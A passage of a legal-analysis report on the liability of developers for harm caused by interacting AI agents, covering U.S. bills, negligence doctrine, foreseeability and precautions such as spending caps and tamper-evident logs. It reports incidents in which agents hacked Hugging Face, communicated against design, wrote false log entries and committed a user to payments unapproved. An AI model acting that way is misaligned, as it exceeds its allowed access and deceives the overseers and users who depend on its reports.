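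The other limit is that the bill may not cover models that are never released. It defines developers broadly enough to include companies that build systems for their own use, but it judges whether a design is defective at the time of "sale or distribution". That could exclude the unreleased research model that OpenAI blames for most of the Hugging Face attack. Ramakrishnan sees the same weakness in product liability law generally and considers it a reason to rely on negligence, which also applies to careless testing.

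### Senate proposals from autumn 2026

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks among a different group of senators: Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not published the text by mid-September 2026.

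Cruz has described the risks under discussion as biological or nuclear. A duty limited to those risks would exclude every loss that interacting agents have caused. The draft would also override state AI laws and could displace AB 316, depending on its wording.

Hawley has meanwhile focused on hacking. After the attack on Hugging Face and further incidents involving government websites, Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not clearly establish who is liable. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that state tort law was flexible enough to help. According to Roll Call, he thought criminal law might be harder to use because hacking offences can require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but it expressly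 excludes claims for negligent software design.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy want to amend that statute through their AI Agent Accountability Act. According to the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators, who run agents, would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Both could face civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

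The bill's test for developers is close to negligence, which is significant because the bill carries criminal penalties. Two days before announcing it, Hawley described a plan to make AI firms liable for *reckless* design, according to Roll Call. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, whereas a company can fail to install reasonable safeguards by mistake. The final wording will therefore determine how much a prosecutor or victim must prove about what the developer's staff were thinking.

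Reports differ on whether the bill has been introduced. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) refers to plans to introduce it, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as already introduced. Hawley's news release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says that the senators "announced" it. The bill is not law. Roll Call notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

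Other members of Congress have proposed broader liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### Harm that several agents cause together

None of the statutes or published bill texts discussed here has a rule specifically for harm that several agents cause together, nor do the reported terms of the Thune draft or the Hawley-Murphy bill include one. Some of these measures would still affect such cases.

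The Hawley-Murphy bill could make the biggest difference for a group of agents from one company. As reported, its test for developers is whether they should have known that their agent could hack, not whether they should have expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack. OpenAI was testing that ability, so it could hardly deny knowing about it. The argument would be about its safeguards, and the evidence on those includes the warnings it received in the weeks before the attack.

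When agents from different companies interact in a chain, AB 316 would stop each developer from blaming the harm on its own agent's autonomy. Each could still blame the other companies, because the statute still allows evidence of their fault. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, has a rule on shared fault, but only between a developer and a deployer. It would make each "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused, which contradicts the usual meaning of the term. The bill has no equivalent rule for two developers whose agents fail together. Its rule on inferring a defect would help the victim more, because a defect could still be inferred when another agent contributed to the harm, unless the harm was due solely to causes other than the defect.

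SB 1047 mentioned combinations of models, but only to limit liability. Its definition of critical harm excluded damage from a covered model combined with other software, including other models, unless the covered model materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the damage. A developer whose model played a minor part in an attack by a group of agents could have relied on that exclusion.

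The duty would be hardest to apply to open populations, even if courts adopted Ramakrishnan's extension of it. His test compares an agent with a human who did the same thing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would easily meet it, because a person who did that would be committing a crime. Pricing programs at petrol stations that watch and match each other's prices would not, since American antitrust law generally allows competitors to do this as long as they make no agreement. If each program does only what a human manager could lawfully do, motorists who overpaid would have no claim under this test.

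## What would reasonable care require of a developer whose agents meet other agents?

A developer breaches its duty of care if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would have taken in its position. Courts have had few chances to apply that test to agents that deal with other agents, but their established ways of judging breach give some guidance. Under these, a developer probably already has to take cheap precautions that it can take alone, such as setting spending limits and keeping records of handoffs. They give much less guidance on precautions that depend on other companies.

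### Weighing the cost of a precaution

The usual standard, as the legal publication Lawfare explains, is what a "reasonably prudent person" would have done, and a jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant met it. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when several broke loose. One drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo.

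Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, partly because crews in a busy wartime harbour were likely to be hasty. The owner therefore had to guard against other people's carelessness, and a developer whose agents work among other companies' agents is in a similar position.

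Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a developer's agents make 10 million handoffs a year, and one in a million causes a loss of $200,000. The developer can expect ten losses a year, totaling $2 million. A check that prevents half of them saves $1 million a year, so reasonable care requires it if it costs less than that.

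Once the developer has adopted the check, the remaining expected loss is $1 million, so a second check that halves it again is worth at most $500,000. If every such check costs more than that, the developer has taken reasonable care, and the five people or businesses that still lose $200,000 apiece each year cannot recover in negligence.

The loss in this calculation includes losses to strangers as well as to the developer and its customers. The burden includes the money spent on a check, any delay it causes users, and any useful work it stops agents from doing. Ramakrishnan sees it as an advantage of negligence law that it considers an activity's benefits to other people.

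The probability of a loss is the hardest figure to find, because no one has reliable failure rates for handoffs between companies' agents. If one handoff in 400,000 caused a loss, expected losses would total $5 million, and reasonable care would require the check even if it cost $1.2 million. Juries rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and they can also reach a verdict by asking what a sensible developer would have done.

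### What other companies do

Industry custom is often easier to prove than a probability. If most developers take a precaution, it must be practical and affordable, and a developer that omitted it will have to explain why. A developer that followed the custom can argue that it was no less careful than its competitors.

Hand set a limit on that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have let the tugs' captains hear the weather forecast and take shelter, but few tug companies supplied them. Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) notes that in ordinary negligence cases, a jury may consider evidence of custom or disregard it completely.

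For interacting agents, this rule matters most where the industry's practices are poor. According to Hammond and colleagues, developers were still testing their systems in isolation in early 2025. If joint testing would have cost little compared with the losses it would have prevented, a developer that kept testing in isolation could not defend itself by showing that its competitors did the same.

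Custom can also help a plaintiff. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, can already ask for approval before taking risky technical steps. So the developer of a purchasing agent would struggle to argue that approval requests are impractical. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further after a catastrophe by imposing extra damages on a developer that had omitted a concrete safety precaution, if at least one comparable developer used it and it would plausibly have prevented the harm.

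### Standards borrowed from human work

Some legal scholars start with the law on people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers and buyers. American agency law requires them to be as careful and competent as others normally are in similar work, and to use any special skills they have. By analogy, an AI purchasing agent should be as careful as a competent human buyer, who would question an order for 10,000 chairs from an office of six people.

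Under agency law, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with good reason to think that the client consents, or in an emergency when the client cannot be reached. The first agent is still responsible to the client for what the subagent does. If courts applied this idea to AI, a developer's responsibility would not end when its agent handed a task to another agent.

But a standard that rises with specialist skill could discourage the best-resourced developers from building specialist agents. They might sell only general-purpose agents and leave the specialist work to smaller companies with less money for safety. Human performance is also a poor benchmark for agents that work on such a large scale. If a careful human clerk made a costly mistake in one handoff out of 10,000, few people would call the clerk negligent. At that rate, the agents in the worked example would cause 1,000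 losses a year, totaling $200 million.

Sharma proposes treating AI engineers as professionals, like doctors. They would need a licence to build commercial AI products, follow mandatory technical and ethical guidelines, and risk losing the licence if they fell below a minimum standard. If a victim sued for malpractice, the court would compare the engineer's decisions with accepted practice among experts. An engineer could follow a minority approach as long as responsible experts supported it.

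This would help with the gap in negligence law for purely financial losses. Sharma describes how courts at first refused to let third parties sue professionals over such losses, then began to allow some of these claims. In *Rusch Factors v. Levin* (1968), for example, a federal court in Rhode Island asked why an innocent party that had relied on an accountant's work should bear the loss. Not every state allows as many of these claims, and New York's *Ultramares* decision shows how narrow the rule can be.

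Sharma also draws a lesson from the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the engineer in charge of that part would catch any mistakes. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and found that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for every structural element. Sharma would apply the same principle to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. If all the agents belong to one company, that person would answer for the handoffs between them as well as for each agent. A chain of agents from different companies usually has no such person, because nobody approves the whole chain.

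In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) doubts that AI work needs a professional standard of care. He thinks such standards suit essential services where the risk of harm is severe and no uniform rule of care is possible. In his view, AI services were not yet essential, and experts might come to agree on rules for much of the work. He therefore prefers strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply ordinary reasonable care where experts agree and a professional standard where the work depends on individual judgement. AI has spread widely since 2024, which weakens his claim that AI services are not essential but not his claim that experts might agree on rules.

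A more serious problem for interacting agents is that malpractice law treats professional custom as the binding standard of care. If tug owners had been professionals in this sense, the custom of not carrying radios might have been a complete defence. If AI engineers customarily tested agents one at a time, a jury could not find that a reasonable engineer would have tested them together. Sharma answers that a professional body would keep improving the guidelines, so the proposal depends on that body demanding more than the industry it comes from.

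### Standards designed for AI

Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard" responds to accidents such as one that *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a 24,000 Swiss franc (about $31,000) corporate sponsorship. He could not pay for the sponsorship, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

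Under Yao's standard, a developer would have to build four features into its agents:

- Before any high-risk act, the agent describes what it plans to do and waits for the user's approval. High-risk acts include those that are irreversible, affect third parties or commit the user to a significant payment.
- When a user might rely on its advice, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
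- During long tasks, the agent regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The company that controls the system keeps records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

A court could look for these features in the agent's code, interface and records, without having to decide whether each output was reasonable. Yao argues that this would be easier for judges and jurors who know little about machine learning. A user who relaxed the controls by choosing an autonomous mode might share the blame for an accident. But a general permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing damaging claims about someone.

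This approach is weak because a feature can exist without working. Yao acknowledges that users may habitually approve everything, and that nobody has yet tested the standard empirically. The standard is also designed around one person and one agent. If two companies' agents agree on a deal that harms a third company, neither approval screen gives the third company a say. Yao says little about long chains of delegation, except that they will complicate the evidence.

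Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers have a fiduciary duty to look for harms that develop too gradually for a user to see in any one conversation. A developer could detect such harms, including growing dependence on an AI companion, in data from many users. Fiduciary duties apply to people such as trustees, who have power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. On Lange's account, a developer that could have detected a pattern of harm but did not would be in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

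The same reasoning applies well to handoffs. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the user sees one odd mistake, while the developer may be able to see the same mistake in 400 other accounts. The duty would also counter an incentive that worries Ramakrishnan, who expects ordinary tort liability to discourage developers from investigating harm because what they find may help someone sue them. Under Lange's approach, not knowing about the harm would not protect them.

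Lange limits the duty to what is reasonable, and wants independent reviewers to examine any claim that monitoring would cost too much. But he bases the duty on the trust that users place in a developer over time, so it does not extend to strangers. It could even work against them, since a developer that owed loyalty only to its users might build an agent that booked every restaurant in town for one of them. Lange also warns that the duty gives developers more power over users, because they must watch people more closely to detect such harms.

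Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule that would make carelessness easier to prove. Normally a plaintiff needs evidence of what the developer did wrong, often from an expert. Under this rule, evidence that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough to put the case before a jury. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness, although it would not have to.

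He offers two definitions of a malfunction. One covers behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a comparable human did it, such as fraud. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Many American states already have a similar rule for defective products. Negligence law also has an old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that do not normally happen without carelessness.

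The rule would make it easier to sue when independent experts are scarce. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test those companies' models. These organisations also depend on the companies for access, so their staff may be reluctant to testify against them.

However, a malfunction is weaker evidence of carelessness in AI than in most products. A bottle that explodes probably left the factory with a fault, but a language model can do something bizarre even after extensive testing. The rule also works best when one agent's behaviour is plainly wrong. It would cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it would not help much with the blocked ambulance in the driving experiment, because both agents had followed the rules they were trained on.

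### Which precautions are specific to interaction?

Two government projects offer more practical examples of what careful companies might do. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary guide mainly for organisations that deploy agents. It covers limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, technical controls and users' responsibilities.

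In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols for communication between agents, and research on agents' security and identity. Its early documents consist mostly of questions, so they are better evidence of which risks experts recognised than of how to control them. Neither the initiative nor Singapore's guide binds an American court, but a plaintiff could still use the guide to argue that a precaution was well known and practical.

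A company can take some of these precautions alone, while others work fully only if other companies cooperate.

| Precaution | Can one company take it alone? |
|---|---|
| Testing agents together | Yes, for its own agents; only partly for other companies' agents |
| Limits on permissions and spending | Yes |
| Human confirmation of irreversible acts | Yes, for acts by its own agents |
| Verifiable agent identity | Only among its own agents |
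| Logs at each handoff | Yes, for its own side of the handoff |
| Monitoring after release | Yes, for its own agents |
| Means to stop agents | Yes, for its own agents |

### Before agents are released

There is good evidence that testing agents together can reveal failures that appear only when they interact, such as two agents keeping each other busy indefinitely. The ambulance experiment and the long exchange between the test agents Ash and Flux each needed only two agents, so a developer could run similar tests cheaply with copies of its own agent.

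Testing against other companies' agents is harder because there are so many combinations. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the results may change whenever a developer updates one of the agents. Reasonable care could not require a company to test every combination. It might require tests with the most common partners, and with simulated partners that make mistakes, lie or stop responding. Singapore's framework recommends testing a system of agents as a whole as well as testing each agent. In January 2026, NIST asked the public which security threats affect multi-agent systems but not single agents.

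Limits on permissions and spending reduce the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause of its mistake. If the developer in the worked example could cap each loss at $10,000, ten losses a year would cost at most $100,000 instead of $2 million. A check that halved the remaining losses would then be worth no more than $50,000 a year. A good limit can make other precautions unnecessary, which is one reason to consider it first.

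The Davos case is the clearest evidence for spending limits. Yao argues that a developer or deployer may be liable if it lets an agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or some other control. When agents interact, the limits also have to apply to tasks that one agent passes to another. An agent with a $500 limit should not be able to get around it by passing the task to an agent with a $50,000 limit, or by dividing a large purchase among a hundred other agents.

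The software around an agent has to enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore an instruction. For example, OpenAI meant its test agents to work alone, but its systems did not prevent them from communicating. Singapore's framework recommends giving agents only the tools and data they need for their tasks. NIST has asked how companies can restrict an agent's access to its surroundings.

Human confirmation is most useful for acts that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or paying a stranger. It gives someone a chance to catch an error before it leaves the company. Singapore's framework recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and advises organisations to check that this oversight still works over time.

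Confirming 10 million handoffs a year, at one minute each, would take about 167,000 hours, the work of roughly 100 people. If only 1% of the handoffs involved an irreversible act, one person could review all of those. Fewer requests should also make people less likely to approve them automatically, though this needs testing.

Confirmation also has to come from the right person through a safe channel. When two of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied were warned that an account had been hijacked, they checked the warning by asking that same account. In a cross-company chain, a retailer's employee might approve an order without seeing the bank details that the supplier's agent later passes on. Each company can put safeguards on its own irreversible acts, but cannot assume that someone further along the chain will do the same.

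Verifiable identity lets an agent check which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. A company can give each agent a digital credential and have the agent sign its messages, so that an impostor cannot easily imitate it. Most of the evidence for verifiable identity comes from failures in systems that lacked it. In the same study, for example, a researcher impersonated one agent's owner and persuaded the agent to spread a false warning.

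Singapore's framework recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper asking how organisations should identify agents, delegate authority to them and trace their actions back to the people behind them.

Identifying who sent a message does not establish that the message is correct, because attackers can hijack a genuine agent and an identifiable agent can make a mistake. A credential is also of little use if the companies that receive it do not check it. This precaution therefore depends on other companies adopting compatible systems, which limits what the duty can require of one developer.

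### Once agents are at work

Handoff logs prevent few accidents by themselves, but they make it possible to find the cause of an accident and stop the next one. A useful log would record what an agent received, what it passed on, which permissions came with the task and whether a person approved it. Yao would also have the company record the agent's tool use and the state of the system.

Records help only if they are trustworthy. In a tamper-evident log, each entry typically includes a mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who later changes an entry leaves a mismatch. The fingerprints do not reveal entries that were false when written, as some were in OpenAI's July tests. The logging software therefore needs to record the agent's actions directly, and the agent should have no access to it.

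A developer may be reluctant to keep records that could be used as evidence against it. Yao proposes letting courts draw an unfavourable conclusion from missing or selective records, or making the company that controlled them prove its case. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) compares good records to a doctor's consultation notes, which help a patient find out where the treatment went wrong.

Each company can keep a log of its own side of a handoff without anyone's permission. If both do, an investigator can compare what one agent sent with what the other received. Customers' privacy and trade secrets may make companies unwilling to share more than that. Singapore's framework recommends logging agents' actions so that people can monitor them, and NIST's concept paper asks how to link those records to a particular agent and the person who authorised it.

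Monitoring after release can reveal problems that testing missed, especially those that develop slowly. Singapore's framework recommends releasing agents gradually, monitoring them continuously and setting alerts for unusual behaviour. NIST has also asked how to monitor the environments in which agents work.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack. This is some evidence that monitoring can work, although the company made that estimate after it knew what to look for. Detection alone is not enough, since OpenAI's staff let the test continue after a security alert in June. The written procedures Lange recommends, which set out what happens after an alert and who is responsible, are therefore as important as the monitoring itself.

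A developer can watch its own agents for signs of trouble, such as a sudden increase in messages or the same instruction spreading from one agent to another, but it usually cannot see a pattern that involves several companies. If three companies' agents each make a few unusual payments, only someone who can see all three sets of records may notice that the payments are connected.

Being able to stop agents limits the damage when other precautions fail. Some of the best evidence comes from the 2010 flash crash. According to the American regulators' report, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The exchange could do this because it controlled the market, whereas a single trading firm could have stopped only its own programs.

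Even a company with full control has to deal with the cause of a problem before it restarts its agents. OpenAI erased one message board when it rebuilt its shared service, but the agents started another soon after the tests resumed. Singapore's framework recommends having a way to take malfunctioning agents offline, and NIST has asked how well companies can undo an agent's unwanted actions.

Stopping agents abruptly can also cause harm. During the flash crash, many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too quickly. The pauses protected each firm but together left too few buyers, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. A developer should therefore plan what happens to unfinished work when it switches its agents off. A purchasing agent, for example, might cancel any order it has not yet paid for and tell the supplier's agent that it has stopped.

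## Can a developer foresee what its agents will do among other agents?

A developer does not have to guard against harm that no reasonable developer would have anticipated. Nobody can predict in detail what agents will do once they start reacting to each other, but the general kinds of harm are by now familiar. A victim's chances of winning therefore depend a good deal on how precisely the court describes the harm, which varies among American courts.

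### Where foreseeability enters a claim

In most American states, a negligence claim can fail for lack of foreseeability at three points: duty, breach and legal cause. The judge decides duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railroad guard accidentally caused a passenger's package to fall, the fireworks inside exploded, and Helen Palsgraf was injured some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone standing where she was. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes care to everyone, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, under legal cause.

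*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that states still disagree about whether foreseeability should help determine if a duty exists. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from the duty question. Most states keep it, and in some, judges look closely at the facts of the accident before letting a jury hear the case.

When jurors consider breach, they ask how likely and how serious the harm would have looked beforehand, the P and L in Learned Hand's formula. The exact injury does not matter at this stage. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

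Legal cause concerns the injury that happened. A claim can fail on legal cause if the defendant could not have foreseen the type of injury, the victim or the chain of events. A developer whose agent did harm among other agents will probably mainly argue that it could not have foreseen the chain of events, since that is the most unusual part of the case.

### The developer's argument

The argument that developers cannot foresee what their AI systems will do was made long before anyone sold AI agents. The World Economic Forum (2015) predicted that AI systems would come to behave in ways their creators could not possibly foresee, and pointed out that negligence liability depends on foreseeability. According to *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024), AI companies often claim that they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Developers can also cite *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the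 California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill that later barred the "autonomous AI" defence. It accepted that autonomous systems can behave in ways developers do not foresee.

Abungu discusses the scholar Yavar Bathaee, who asked how a "reasonable person" could foresee what an AI system will do if the people who built it cannot. This is harder when agents interact, because a developer can study its own agent for months but has no access to the inner workings of a competitor's agent, and it cannot study one that a competitor will release next year. If the two agents cause harm together, the developer may have studied only its own.

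### Abungu's answer

Abungu replies that developers chose this unpredictability. Engineers routinely define a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a practice called abstraction. A developer that trains a large neural network sets a goal and leaves the method to the training process, because the result is more accurate than a simpler model that people could inspect. The developer also decides how much the agent may do without supervision. Abungu concludes that a company should not be able to use its ignorance as a defence if it gave up understanding and control to get better performance.

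American courts have sometimes reasoned this way about evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, so no one could testify about how it happened. California's highest court made the hotel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

Abungu considers the objection that complex systems are unpredictable by nature, and answers that developers could make them less so by designing them differently. He also rejects the defence that the whole industry uses the same methods, much as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*. But the alternatives he lists, such as decision trees and small neural networks, cannot do most of what people want from agents, so choosing between designs is close to choosing whether to build agents at all. He partly concedes this when he writes that the risks of abstraction are inseparable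 from its benefits.

The older cases he cites show that courts can be generous to victims of strange accidents. In *Bunting v. Hogsett* (1891), a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track, and it injured a passenger in a second crash. In a New York case from 1938, *In re Guardian Casualty*, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. Both courts held that the injuries were foreseeable. The courts in *Palsgraf* and *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866) ruled against the injured parties. The *Ryan* court limited liability for a carelessly started fire to its "natural and ordinary" consequences, which makes the case an unfavorable precedent for anyone harmed by an error that spread through a long series of agents.

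Abungu's solution focuses on the duty stage, where a judge can end a case before a jury hears it. He would change nothing in states such as Oregon, whose courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let policy arguments defeat it. He would accept those arguments there only in extraordinary circumstances, for instance if recognising a duty would endanger national security.

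The biggest change would come in states such as New York, where judges examine duty case by case. Abungu wants those judges to treat one broad category of harm as foreseeable, namely any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent the defendant developed. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

Abungu illustrates the difference with a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that an unpredictable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data caused the mistake. A New York judge might accept that and dismiss the claim. Under Abungu's rule, the family would get past the duty stage, and a jury would decide whether the developer had been careful and whether this harm was close enough to the risks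 it should have anticipated.

The scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries cannot make anyone more careful. Abungu answers this objection by saying that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that easier access to court is worth having anyway. He also rejects the complaint that his rule would discourage innovation, because it covers few cases and careful developers could still win them.

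The proposal would help with fewer multi-agent accidents than its reasoning suggests. It excludes purely economic loss, which accounts for most of the documented harm from interacting agents. It also assumes that a plaintiff who gets past the duty stage will be treated fairly at the later ones. That is plausible for one agent in one hospital, but when several companies' agents are involved, the claim could easily fail on legal cause because the chain of events is so unusual.

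The argument about opacity is also weaker for groups of agents. The programs in the flash crash and the Amazon price spiral were simple enough for their owners to understand completely, but the owners did not expect what the programs did together. Transparent models would not have prevented either event. The part of Abungu's argument about autonomy still holds, because each owner chose to let a program react to strangers' programs without a sensible limit.

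MacKenzie (2025), a retired judge, writes in *AI Tort Liability* that the principles American courts have used for more than a century can deal with harm from AI agents without change. He may be right about states that already presume a duty, but a New York plaintiff could still lose at the first stage, when the court decides whether the developer owed a duty.

### How precisely must the developer foresee the harm?

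Suppose two bakery chains each buy about 100 tonnes of flour a month, at $500 a tonne, using purchasing agents from different developers. The mill's website displays the size of the latest order. Each agent treats the other's order as a sign of a coming shortage and orders 20% more than the other did. One night the first agent orders 100 tonnes, the second orders 120, the first orders 144, and so on. After ten orders each, the second chain has bought about 10,200 tonnes, more than eight years' supply, and goes bankrupt because it can't pay the $5.1 million it owes the mill.

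The second chain sues the developer of the first chain's agent. Its loss is purely economic, which would probably defeat the claim in most states, so we assume that a statute has removed that obstacle and that only foreseeability is in dispute.

The developer will describe the harm narrowly: two agents from different companies each misread a mill's website and took turns raising their orders by a fifth, until one owner had eight years' supply of flour. Nobody could have predicted that sequence of events. A judge who examines duty case by case might dismiss the claim on that description, and a jury that accepted it would probably find no legal cause.

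The bakery's lawyers will describe the same night more broadly, as a case of automated traders reacting to each other until one committed its owner to an absurd transaction. The two Amazon pricing bots publicly did something very similar in 2011. On this description the bakery has a strong case, because a reasonable developer would have known that such things happen, and a cap on each month's orders would have cost almost nothing.

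Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course, which favours the bakery. In *Tetro v. Town of Stratford* (1983), which Abungu cites, a Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Abungu reports that Herbosch takes a similar view of AI, under which a developer or user can be liable if the category of harm was foreseeable. The law professor Gabriel Weil also wants courts to ask about the general risk when they consider legal cause.

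English law has the same preference, though two cases show how much discretion it leaves to courts. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The lamp caused an explosion that nobody could have expected, and the boy was badly burned. He won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. A year later, in *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slid into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted because of an unknown chemical reaction and burned a worker. The worker lost because the Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different risk from a splash, although both cause burns.

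A description can also be too broad. If the question were whether AI agents might cause someone financial loss, the answer would always be yes, and foreseeability would no longer exclude anything. One sensible check is whether a developer could have used the description to choose a precaution. Knowing that "agents may cause losses" would not help with that choice, but knowing that "purchasing agents can escalate by reacting to each other" would give a developer reason to limit orders, which would have protected the bakery. Esper and Keating make a related point about duty, which they think judges should define generally enough to guide conduct in similar situations.

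Suppose the agents were buying a scarce drug for two hospitals, and a patient at a third hospital died because the supplier had run out. The death is a personal injury, so Abungu's rule might apply. But the family would have to show misuse, misalignment or malfunction, and each agent did more or less what its developer designed it to do. Yao lists deviation from the assigned task, along with foreseeability, among the factors that matter for liability. Neither agent clearly deviated, unless a court reads "buy what the hospital needs" into the assignment.

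### When someone else's agent intervenes

The developer of the first flour agent can also argue that the second agent placed the orders that bankrupted its owner. American lawyers call a later event a superseding cause if it was unusual enough to relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

California's standard jury instructions make this difficult to establish. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove that the other party's misconduct came later, that a reasonable person would consider it a highly unusual or extraordinary response, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that the resulting harm differed in kind from the harm the defendant's own conduct was likely to cause. The second agent's orders did come later, but a purchasing agent that buys more when it detects a shortage is hardly extraordinary, and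 over-ordering is the harm to expect from an agent with no limit. The second agent's contribution would not by itself excuse the developer either. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor in the harm is responsible even if something else was also a substantial factor.

*Scott v. Shepherd* (1773) is a much older case with the same structure. A man threw a lit firework into a crowded English market. It landed by a stallholder, and someone threw it away to protect himself and the goods. Another stallholder did the same, and the firework put out Scott's eye. The court still held the original thrower liable. Abungu finds an early form of foreseeability reasoning in the dissenting judgment. The case helps a plaintiff when each agent in a chain reacts predictably to what it receives.

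The comparison is imperfect because the stallholders were people. California's instruction refers to a third party's misconduct, and an agent is not a person who can commit misconduct. If the second chain and its developer both took reasonable care, the first developer may have no misconduct to point to. A court might then treat the second agent like a storm or other natural event, which can also break the chain of causation if it is extraordinary enough. AB 316, now in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, does not settle the matter because it still lets a defendant present evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", but does not mention someone else's agent that misbehaved without anyone being at fault.

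The chain of causation is more likely to break if the second agent does something of a different kind. Suppose it responds to the first agent's large order by hacking into the mill's computers to cancel it, and exposes the bank details of the mill's other customers. Those customers would have trouble suing the first agent's developer, because failing to limit flour orders created no obvious danger to anyone's bank details. They would have a better claim against the developer of the agent that did the hacking.

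A person who manipulates an agent raises a different problem. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), which covers intentional and criminal acts, a defendant is not liable if it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation it had created. English law may protect developers more. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, issued a statement on liability for AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's summary, the statement compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that criminals misuse knives but is not generally liable when one does. The developer would likewise be unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer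 could and should have prevented it.

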